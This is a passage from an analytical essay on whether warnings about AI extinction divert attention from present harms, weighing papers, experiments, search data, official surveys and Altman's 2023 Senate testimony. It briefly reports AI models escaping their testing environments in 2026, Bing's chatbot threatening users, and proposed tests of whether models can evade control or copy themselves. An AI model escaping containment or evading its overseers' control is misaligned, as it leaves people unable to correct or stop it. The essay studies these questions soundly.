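On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California's laws on deepfakes, the governor's veto of a bill on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order, which also covered bias and fraud. These examples show that officials went on dealing with present harms while extinction was in the news, but not how much they would have done without the warnings. The vetoed bill could even be an example of the distraction that critics describe, if legislators spent much of a session on it. The paper bases its broader claim,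 that interest in present harms grew or held steady, largely on data that the blogger Erich Grunewald collected in 2023, and it calls part of that evidence "suggestive".

One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper lists this affiliation under Uuk's name. It is a reason to look closely at the choice of examples, which do lean one way, but not a reason to reject the reasoning, which anyone can check. The Institute's critics also have institutional interests.

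Swoboda and colleagues also concede more than their conclusion suggests. They deny that the four effects necessarily lead to *significant* distraction, but allow that the effects could lead to *some*, "in principle and in practice". In their example, about data governance, someone worried about present harms may want a developer to clean bias and toxic language out of its training data first. On certain views of existential risk, that work would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a developer with one budget has to choose which concern to address first. Once both sides accept that some distraction is possible, they disagree only about how much there is, and two anecdotes about companies cannot settle that.

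The list of effects also omits the critics' claims that blame shifts from companies to machines and that authorities may put off enforcing existing law while legislators design a new regulator. Critics who rely on these claims can accept everything in the table.

### How a critic could repair the argument

The linking premise is easier to repair. Swoboda and colleagues state it as a universal claim, and they reasonably object that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. A critic can limit the premise to institutions where attention and resources are zero-sum.

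Imagine a legislative committee with time to take six AI bills through a session. It has scheduled six bills on hiring, benefits and surveillance. After a wave of extinction warnings, the chair replaces two of them with bills on frontier models. The critic can now argue:

- Effects premise: the warnings led the committee to take up two bills on frontier models.
- Linking premise: the committee had time for only six bills, and the two that it dropped dealt with present harms.
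- Conclusion: in this committee, in this session, the warnings diverted attention from present harms.

This version needs only one effect instead of four, and its linking premise is a matter of record, but the critic has to prove the effects premise with evidence from a particular institution. The minutes might show that the chair swapped the bills, but the critic must also show that the warnings were the reason. The conclusion is also much narrower, since another committee may have received extra sitting days for frontier models and kept all its other bills. To defend the distraction hypothesis as a general claim, the critic would have to find many cases like the first and few like the second.

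### Whether worries about AI are complements

Many who disagree with the critics think the two worries about AI reinforce each other, because a person who learns that AI may be dangerous in one way becomes readier to believe that it is dangerous in another, and less inclined to trust the companies that make it. In economists' terms, they see the worries as complements, like printers and ink, where having more of one makes people want more of the other. The critics treat them as substitutes, where people choose one in place of the other.

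Some of this disagreement arises because one side measures present harms' share of the attention paid to AI, while the other measures the amount they receive. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 articles on AI a month, of which 16 (80 percent) are about present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it runs 50, of which 20 (40 percent) are about present harms. Their share has halved, but they get four more articles because total coverage of AI has more than doubled. If the newspaper would have stayed at 20 articles without the warnings, the warnings increased coverage of present harms. Total attention to AI can easily grow this way in a newspaper, which can drop stories about other subjects, but much less easily in an office with a fixed staff who all already work on AI.

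Brauner and Chan made a different argument that the two concerns complement each other, based on causes and remedies, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, 2023). Both were doctoral students who had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They wrote that distraction was the most common concern they had heard about the statement, and they called the opposition between ongoing harms and emerging risks a "false dichotomy".

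They trace both present harms and existential risk to the same root causes, one of which is that developers do not know how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example is software meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most, which used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Because of institutional racism, less money had been spent on Black patients, so the software discriminated against them. Someone who studies alignment would recognize the mistake, since the software was optimizing a measure that didn't match what people wanted. The same mistake could do far more damage in a far more capable system.

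The other root cause is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. Brauner and Chan mention Microsoft's hurried release of its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch benefits software, which the authorities adopted in the name of efficiency. The Dutch case fits this second cause better than the first. The authorities chose to include nationality in the model, so the problem was more their lack of accountability than software behaving in ways they didn't intend.

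Brauner and Chan propose four remedies, and these overlap to different degrees:

- Democratic oversight of computing power and data. Governments could monitor who uses large amounts of computing power, and for what. That might reveal a dangerous training run, but software that scores benefit applications uses far too little to attract notice.
- Independent audits, with standards that national agencies enforce. One inspectorate could serve both purposes. Its staff would still have to divide their time between, say, comparing a face recognition system's error rates across groups and testing whether a frontier model can evade control.
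- Meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI in the riskiest applications, such as lethal autonomous weapons. Here the overlap is large. People who supervise an advanced model without access to its reasoning are in much the same position as the Dutch civil servants who had to review unexplained scores.
- More money for safety, transparency and research on social impacts, including public money for groups outside the industry. The two fields could both gain from a larger budget, and then compete over how to divide it.

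Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction risk. Their argument is a fairly strong answer to misallocation, since money spent on a shared remedy is not wasted whichever view is right. It is a weaker answer to diversion, because common causes make it possible for officials to deal with both problems at once, but officials may still choose remedies that reach only frontier models.

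Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the objection to the extinction statement on the day it appeared, publicly admitted in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individuals' opinions from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and he thought events had borne out neither worry. In his view, the AI ethics and AI safety coalitions had repeatedly benefited from each other since the Biden order of 2023, despite being generally unwilling to work together. His view is directly relevant to diversion, and it is somewhat more credible because he was retracting his own position. But it is an observer's judgment, and he gave no count of what each coalition gained or lost.

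Some AI safety advocates complain of the reverse, that campaigns against bias have hurt their cause. They say that Republicans in Washington came to associate the word "safety" with those campaigns and stopped listening to warnings about catastrophe as well. If they are right, the two causes can damage each other without competing for anyone's time.

The warnings have also given some of the industry's opponents on the left a new argument. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation* in September, Futrelle (2026) drew two lessons from reports of AI's destructive power: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in *Current Affairs*, leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why "ruthless private companies" have so much power over the human future. Bender and Gebru have asked much the same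 question for years. Two magazines are a small sample, and *Jacobin*, also on the left, used the same moment to direct its readers back to present harms.

The career of Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, shows that one person can hold both concerns. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recounts spending the first months of 2026 trying to stop Google from giving the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. He drafted a plan for an internal review body, took it to senior executives, and signed a letter against classified contracts with more than 600 other employees. Google signed a contract anyway, and Turner resigned. The contract stated that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner notes that this language is not binding.

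His account also counts against the view that concern about extinction reliably carries over to present uses of AI. Turner had also appealed to Bengio, Russell and Hassabis, all of whom have warned publicly about existential risk. He writes that of the people he approached, only Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, took any visible action. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration is part of the explanation. If he is right, political pressure was an obstacle that would have existed even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. He does not blame a preoccupation with extinction, and Russell had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years.

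### The case for taking small chances seriously

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price develops the reply that he and Connelly made to *Nature*'s editorial in 2023. He defends the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they check for heart attacks in many patients who turn out not to be having one, because missing a real one would be much worse.

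His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, had warned that the seals could fail in the cold, and they argued against the launch the night before. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure per launch, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated it at about 1 in 100.

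Price suggests borrowing a stricter standard for AI from commercial aviation, since eight billion lives could be at stake. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the chance of a serious accident is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is at least a million times higher. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above the limit.

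Price concludes that people who want to set aside a possible danger of extinction need a much stronger case than people who want to examine it, because mistakenly dismissing a real danger would do far more harm than mistakenly worrying about an unreal one. Before setting the danger aside, even experts must have considered how likely they are to be wrong.

Price anticipates the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if small probabilities count, someone could forbid almost anything by inventing a disaster so enormous that even a minuscule chance of it outweighs everything else. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This reply works against critics who roughly accept what the worried experts say, but it does little against Loi and colleagues, who doubt that the percentages measure anything. Price's answer to them is that decision-makers often have to rely on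 experts' imprecise judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice.

He also warns against attacking people who bring bad news. Those with interests at stake often disparage them, and he thinks institutions should filter out such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. That exception allows much of what the critics say. The Thiokol engineers were more believable because they warned against something their own managers went on to approve. Hinton and Coxon resemble the engineers, since Hinton left Google to speak freely and Coxon gave up a career in the industry. Altman is different because critics can plausibly argue that his warnings helped his company.

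Even if Price is right about all of this, he has shown only that officials should take the risk seriously. He has not shown how much of their time it should get, especially since other risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, meet the same low standard. Price accepts that time and money are limited and recommends a "joined-up approach". Decisions about AI today may limit the choices available later, so he thinks governance should deal with both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

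Like the reply Price wrote with Connelly, this argument addresses only the misallocation objection. If extinction warnings do pull officials away from present harms, Price has given a reason to accept some of that loss.

### Existential risk that builds up from present harms

Both sides usually assume that present harms and existential risks are separate. In 2023 Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this remark as typical of this assumption and argues against separating the two.

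Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. According to the *decisive* hypothesis, it would come as an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. According to the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions would weaken society over time, until some event triggered a collapse from which it could not recover. Her examples include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers. Even if society could survive each of these alone, together they could wear down democratic institutions, markets and trust. Because these depend on one another, a failure in one spreads to the rest, and the weakened society might then collapse after an event that a healthy one would have withstood.

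A toy calculation shows that the hypothesis depends less on the number of harms than on whether courts, regulators and voters repair the damage as fast as it occurs. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, and a certain shock would destroy it if it had fewer than 60 left. AI disruptions remove 8 points a year, and repairs restore 5. After 13 years the society has 61 points and would survive the shock, but a year later it has 58 and would not. If repairs restored 8 points a year, it would survive the same shock at any time. The calculation leaves out that real disruptions would also aggravate one another.

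The Dutch scandal illustrates both possibilities. It gave many people good reason to distrust the state, but the government's fall and the tax administration's fine suggest that society could still respond. Anyone arguing for the accumulative hypothesis has to identify harms that would prevent such a response, such as surveillance that silences the people who would have complained, and explain why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh recognizes that the hypothesis involves a critical threshold but leaves others to estimate it.

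If the accumulative hypothesis is correct, an official who moves from work on hiring software to work on frontier models may be leaving one source of existential risk for another. Attention could still be diverted from present harms, and that would be worse than either side had thought. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore reconciles the two concerns without refuting the critics, who can use it to argue for their own priorities on terms that people worried about extinction already accept.

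Many critics would not want to rely on this argument, however. If present harms matter as steps toward collapse, officials have a reason to rank them by how much they weaken institutions. Disinformation would probably rank near the top, and a wrongful arrest that nobody hears about near the bottom. Buolamwini's "excoded" people would matter for what their mistreatment might lead to. Loi and colleagues, who object to calculations that override rights, could fairly complain that this ranking does too.

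### A different division

In November 2026 Narayanan and two other researchers announced a nonprofit, STABL, and proposed a different way of dividing the debate. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow such a transformation, including regulation, professional norms and organizational inertia.

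People who believe in AI's power but overlook the bottlenecks expect superintelligence to remake society on its own. Many chief executives of AI companies hold this view, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI's improvement because they also assume that nothing else could contain it. The opposite group understands the bottlenecks but treats existing institutions as fixed and insists that technology fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues credit this group with knowing how to blunt AI's impact, but fault it for defending the status quo for its own sake. They place themselves among the few who take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously.

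The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published the year before through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They objected to treating AI as a separate, possibly superintelligent species, as they thought both utopian and dystopian visions of the future did.

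Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defenses against AI risks, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they do not want to rely on keeping such models out of the wrong hands. The society in the toy calculation was losing resilience. A benefits office that can notice a faulty system, go back to manual decisions and repay people quickly would do less damage with biased software and would also cope better if an AI agent broke into its computers.

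Like Price, they advise on where attention should go, which bears on misallocation. They say that the neglect of their area has polarized the other communities, but they do not claim to know whether extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms.

Both of the older camps have grounds to object. People who work on present harms often want to stop a particular use of AI. Kapoor and colleagues' examples of excessive caution are resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice, where they see clear benefits. But a rule that keeps a tax authority from scoring families by nationality also preserves the status quo, and does so justifiably. People who fear loss of control can object that the bottlenecks do not slow every danger equally. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but the models that broke out of their testing environments in 2026 did not need any institution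 to adopt them first.

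## Whether extinction warnings lower concern about present harms

Researchers can run experiments on public concern, so it is the easiest place to test for distraction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The results are more mixed than the title suggests, but they make a large effect on public concern unlikely.

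### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments between February and June 2024 through Prolific, an online platform that supplies survey participants. Study 1 had 3,000 participants from the US, Study 2 had 1,500 each from the US and the UK, and Study 3 had 4,800 from the US. Nobody could take part in more than one study.

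In each study, one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, with a short introductory text under each. Another group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi use "immediate risks" to mean present harms such as bias and misinformation, as well as job losses. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three sets of texts would have the same tone.

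Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated only *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). They used all three measures in Study 3.

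The headlines about existential threats had the effect one would expect on the risk they described. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1, and by 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction hypothesis concerns what the same headlines did to ratings of present harms, compared with the control group:

| Measure | Study | Scale | Change in rating of present harms | P | Adjusted P |
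|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they put them on record in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to be significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P values correct for this.

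Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of these is significant after adjustment. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing present harms, which goes against the distraction hypothesis. The seventh change, a fall in perceived impact in Study 2, just misses significance after adjustment.

That fall matters more than most near misses, because perceived impact should fall if, as BMJ argued, extinction makes present harms look trivial. A reader could accept that biased software is common and still think it matters less than they did before reading five headlines. In the same study, the perceived likelihood of present harms rose by 0.36. If concern were likelihood multiplied by impact, and both started at 6, concern would go from 36 to about 35.5. People may not combine the two in this way, but the calculation shows why a fall in impact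 alone need not mean that people worry less.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, but it had no British participants, and its participants rated every statement about present harms, whereas each participant in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. The fall in Study 2 may have been due to chance, or it may have come mainly from the British half of the sample, in which case Study 3 could not have detected it. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on immediate harms mixed and conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction.

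### How large a fall is still possible

A result that isn't significant can mean that an effect is tiny or that the study was too imprecise to detect it. The published figures for impact in Study 3 are enough to tell roughly which. The P value of 0.45 puts the estimate of 0.11 about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error must be about 0.15. A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from −0.18 to +0.40.

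Study 3 therefore makes it unlikely that the headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by more than about 0.18 points on a ten-point scale. The average would fall by that much if 18 in every 100 people lowered their rating by one point and nobody else changed theirs. The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is more than twice that limit.

Relying on Study 3 alone, however, makes Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion look somewhat better supported than it is. Assuming the two studies were equally precise, their estimates average about −0.16, with an interval from −0.36 to +0.05. The interval includes zero, but most of it is below zero, as the critics would predict. The average is itself questionable, because the two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce, which suggests that the difference in samples or questions mattered.

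The headlines were also a mild treatment. They raised the rating for existential risks by only 0.31 on Study 3's ten-point capability scale, and the increase was not significant after adjustment. If every gain for existential risk came at the expense of present harms, the rating for present harms should have fallen by 0.31. It rose by 0.14, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.39 by the same calculation as before. The experiment therefore counts against a one-for-one trade, but it could have missed one in which present harms lose a third of what existential risk gains. A loss that small would be negligible after five headlines but might add up over a year of them.

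A harder problem is that many people in the control group, who read no headlines in the experiment, must already have seen the pause letter, the extinction statement or the resulting coverage in 2023. If that coverage had lowered concern about present harms, it would have done so equally in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably heard the warnings before.

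In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), Hoes made a more careful claim than the title does. She said only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones, and the data support that claim well. There is little reason to suspect her of favoring the people who warn of extinction. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts her finding but objects that she announced it by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", and infers that any bias she had was against them.

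### When people have to choose

Ratings also let someone give every risk an 8, a limitation that more participants would not fix. Distraction is about which risk comes first when people can't attend to all of them. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate risks, which is surprising if existential risks include human extinction. They may have used the upper part of the scale for anything serious.

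Hoes and Gilardi did collect some measures that come closer to a choice. They asked people in the earlier studies to rank risks, to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, to say whether they supported AI governance and policies. The article lists these among 19 outcomes, but its results section covers only capability, likelihood and impact. The petition and policy results would be especially useful, because reading about extinction could change what people sign or support even if it doesn't change their worries. The data are public, so other researchers can check these outcomes.

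For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues made 1,063 Americans choose between messages about AI. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 15 questions showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. Each respondent saw every message about three times, so the researchers could calculate how strong each was relative to the others.

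Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the public does not dismiss every large-scale danger.

In polls where people don't have to choose between them, concern about losing control of AI and concern about its effect on jobs look about equally strong. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about loss of control, and one in which 57 percent say they are concerned about jobs. When people have to choose, far more pick jobs. If the public has limited attention for AI, present harms seem more likely to hold it.

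This gives the critics only limited comfort, because the present harms that did well are not the ones they write about most. The six themes did not include biased decisions, surveillance or corporate accountability, and inequality, the theme closest to the critics' concerns, did poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that stories of AI bias may seem as abstract to many people as stories of extinction. A campaign about chatbots and children could draw attention away from a biased benefits system as effectively as a campaign about superintelligence.

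The test has other weaknesses. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can make a whole theme look weak, as happened with mental health. People who find a message compelling in a survey may never contact anyone. And the test measured which messages are stronger, not whether reading one weakens the others. Measuring that would have required a group that never saw the extinction messages.

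To reduce the risk of extinction, Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They argue that public anger over present harms could lead to testing before release, independent audits and liability, which would also help against catastrophes. They call this plausible but not guaranteed, since the anger might lead only to age limits for chatbots. Contrary to the usual complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms, they think it fails to engage the public at all, in which case it could hardly distract many people.

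### Searches, followers and grants

People's behavior over months is harder to interpret than an experiment, but studying it avoids the problem of brief exposure. Erich Grunewald's 2023 data, which Swoboda and colleagues relied on, cover attention to present harms before and after that spring's extinction warnings. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the safety community than to the ethics community.

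Most of the analysis uses Google searches since January 2022. Grunewald estimated how search interest in 14 topics, critics and organizations changed when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that interest typically varies. The model controlled for general interest in AI, which could raise all of these searches at once.

The clear changes were evenly split. Searches for two critics rose, Emily Bender by 0.4 standard deviations and the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for two subjects fell, copyright by 0.3 and AI ethics by 0.1. The intervals for the other ten terms, including algorithmic bias at +0.2, included zero. People may have looked Bender up because she was in the news for disputing the extinction warnings. If so, the rise reflects interest in the dispute more than in the harms she studies. "Copyright" is also a poor measure,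 because most searches for it probably have nothing to do with AI.

Searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the wave of warnings than in the months before it, even though the model implies that the warnings reduced them. If the model is right, searches would have risen further without the warnings. But the same rise could have occurred if the warnings had no effect, so this trend, too, cannot show whether they reduced concern.

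There is good reason to doubt the model, which assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that affects both searches for existential risk and searches for the other topics. A Senate hearing where witnesses discussed both extinction and copyright would break that assumption, as would a magazine profile of Bender that mentioned the pause letter. The model also implies that interest in existential risk slightly lowered interest in Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, which makes little sense. Grunewald acknowledged that the model was not accurate and called the evidence weak.

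The other measures suggest growth. Several critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

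These grants make it implausible that the warnings quickly cut off funding for AI ethics, but they don't show how the warnings affected funding in general. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect plans made before the pause letter. The release of ChatGPT also gave donors a reason to spend more. And Ford and MacArthur, the two foundations whose grants Grunewald listed, were already committed to AI ethics. A donor or government research agency without that commitment would be more likely to shift its funding away from the subject.

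More recent search data cast doubt on whether the warnings reached much of the public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the international summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. A present harm seems to have raised public interest in regulation more than any earlier extinction warning. The data cannot show whether a much larger warning would have a different effect, because they end before Jacob Coxon's posts of September 2026, which probably reached more people in one night than most earlier warnings did.

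### A finite pool of worry

Psychologists have studied a more general form of the question for years, mostly in connection with climate change. According to the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, associated with Elke Weber, people can worry only so much, so a new fear reduces older ones. The rival *affect generalization* hypothesis holds that worry spreads, so people alarmed by one threat become more alarmed about others. The two hypotheses correspond to treating worries about AI as substitutes or as complements.

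The pandemic was a natural test because it frightened almost everyone at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished, and participants considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Surveying the same people twice makes the comparison stronger than using two separate samples. But they had no comparison group that escaped the pandemic, and concern about climate might have grown over those 14 months without it.

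Other studies do find that concern about one threat can fall when another arises. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, mentions evidence that climate worry, online discussion of climate and attention to climate news all fell during the pandemic, and that climate worry falls during armed conflicts. It calls the evidence for the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis mixed.

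One reason for the disagreement may be that people can give a risk lower priority without worrying less about it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* distinguishes the finite pool of worry from what it calls rational prioritization, in which people facing an acute threat deliberately give a chronic one lower priority for a while. Someone who does this may still feel, and report on a rating scale, as much worry about air pollution as before, but would accept more of it until the emergency passed. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings would not detect such a change in attitudes to AI.

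The hypothesis may also help the critics less than it first appears to. In the climate research, new threats that are immediate and personal, such as illness, loneliness, money trouble or war, seem to reduce older worries about a more distant threat. For AI, this suggests that fear of losing a job would reduce fear of extinction, not the reverse. The results of the message test are consistent with this. This could change if extinction came to feel as close as COVID-19 did in March 2020.

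Policy can also be delayed even when public concern doesn't fall. Evensen and colleagues found that public concern about climate held up, but the pandemic delayed climate policies and shifted priorities toward the emergency, according to research cited in *Unveiling the global nexus*. Officials busy with the pandemic in 2020 could have postponed climate work without worrying about climate any less. If extinction warnings affect AI policy in the same way, surveys of public concern will not show the effect.

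### What is known about officials

No experiment comparable to Hoes and Gilardi's has tested whether extinction warnings change how officials divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether it occurs in agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The closest evidence on officials comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey that put the same questions to elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in the late spring of 2022 and of 2023. The second round followed the pause letter and overlapped with the extinction statement.

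Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two rounds, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent over the same year. But Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in support for any specific policy, including several aimed at present harms. Across both rounds, 80 percent favored stricter data privacy rules, 55 percent favored stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions, and 52 percent favored bias audits of hiring software.

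If the warnings had made officials lose interest in present harms, support for bias audits should have fallen. Hatz and colleagues detected no fall, but their survey could easily have missed one. They asked each official about only 5 of 15 policies, so roughly 170 people answered each policy question per round. With groups of that size, a difference of up to about ten percentage points could be chance. The two rounds also involved different people, and ChatGPT appeared between them, so neither the lack of a detectable fall nor the rise in support for regulation is strong evidence about the effect of extinction warnings.

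An official can also say yes to bias audits without having to act on them. Whether she would hold a hearing on them is a better test of diversion, but some 57 percent of these officials thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

State legislators do pass laws on AI, but the available survey of them predates the dispute. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports on 129 state legislators surveyed in late 2021 and early 2022. Given a choice between two views, 73 percent said AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern rather than that they will not be too difficult to address, and the parties barely differed. This could serve as a baseline for a later survey, though only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, and they may have cared about AI more than the rest.

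Jacobson and colleagues also studied how particular bills fared. In 2019 the sponsor of an Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial wanted to require proof that such software was free of bias. After opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the legislature dropped this requirement and unanimously passed a bill about transparency. This was four years before the extinction statement. Legislators who professed concern about ethical risks in general could still lose interest once a bill named a specific one.

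Officials may turn away from present harms even if the public stays as worried about biased software as Hoes and Gilardi found it to be. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff examined whether changes in how the public talked about AI came before changes in how federal policymakers talked about it. This was true for AI in general, but a closer look showed that the public led only when it discussed the economic side of AI. It had no special influence on policymakers' attention to ethics.

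Officials also hear the warnings under different conditions from a survey participant who reads five headlines. Companies that build AI brief officials, testify before them and sell to their agencies. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's report on a survey of American national security professionals, respondents complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation" and of dependence on industry for expertise. One warned that the knowledge gap lets companies shape policy in ways that put profit ahead of the public interest.

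## Whether developers' warnings set officials' agenda in 2023

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, and met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, eight days later. Within months the Senate had held nine forums on AI and Britain had hosted an international summit. Both governments left enough of a record to compare what developers asked for with what officials took up. Senators talked mostly about present harms and money for innovation. The British government paid much more attention to frontier risks, but it had started doing so before Sunak met Altman.

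### Altman before the Senate

Altman asked for more regulation than executives usually do. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, shows that he called government intervention "critical" in his opening statement. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman named three. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape. Independent experts would audit compliance.

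Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and not for what models could do in 2023. He suggested that the threshold might be the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Such a license would not have covered most hiring tools or benefits systems. When senators raised them, Altman did agree to several measures on present harms that were not among his three reforms, including labels on AI-generated images, a national privacy law and a right to keep one's data out of training.

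Thirteen senators asked questions, and most of them asked about present harms or harms they expected soon:

- Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT about a polling place in Minnesota and received a made-up address. She also worried about local newspapers whose work AI companies use without paying.
- Marsha Blackburn wanted to know how songwriters would be compensated.
- Alex Padilla asked about languages other than English, and warned that AI tools could worsen bias.
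- Jon Ossoff asked whether police might seek a search warrant on the strength of a model's prediction.
- Cory Booker was concerned that a few companies would control the technology.
- Josh Hawley kept a list of risks, which by the end included lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation and damage to elections.

Extinction came up directly only twice. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and Altman proposed his three reforms in response. Earlier, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read Altman his own past statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's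 worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said that the technology could "go quite wrong", without mentioning extinction.

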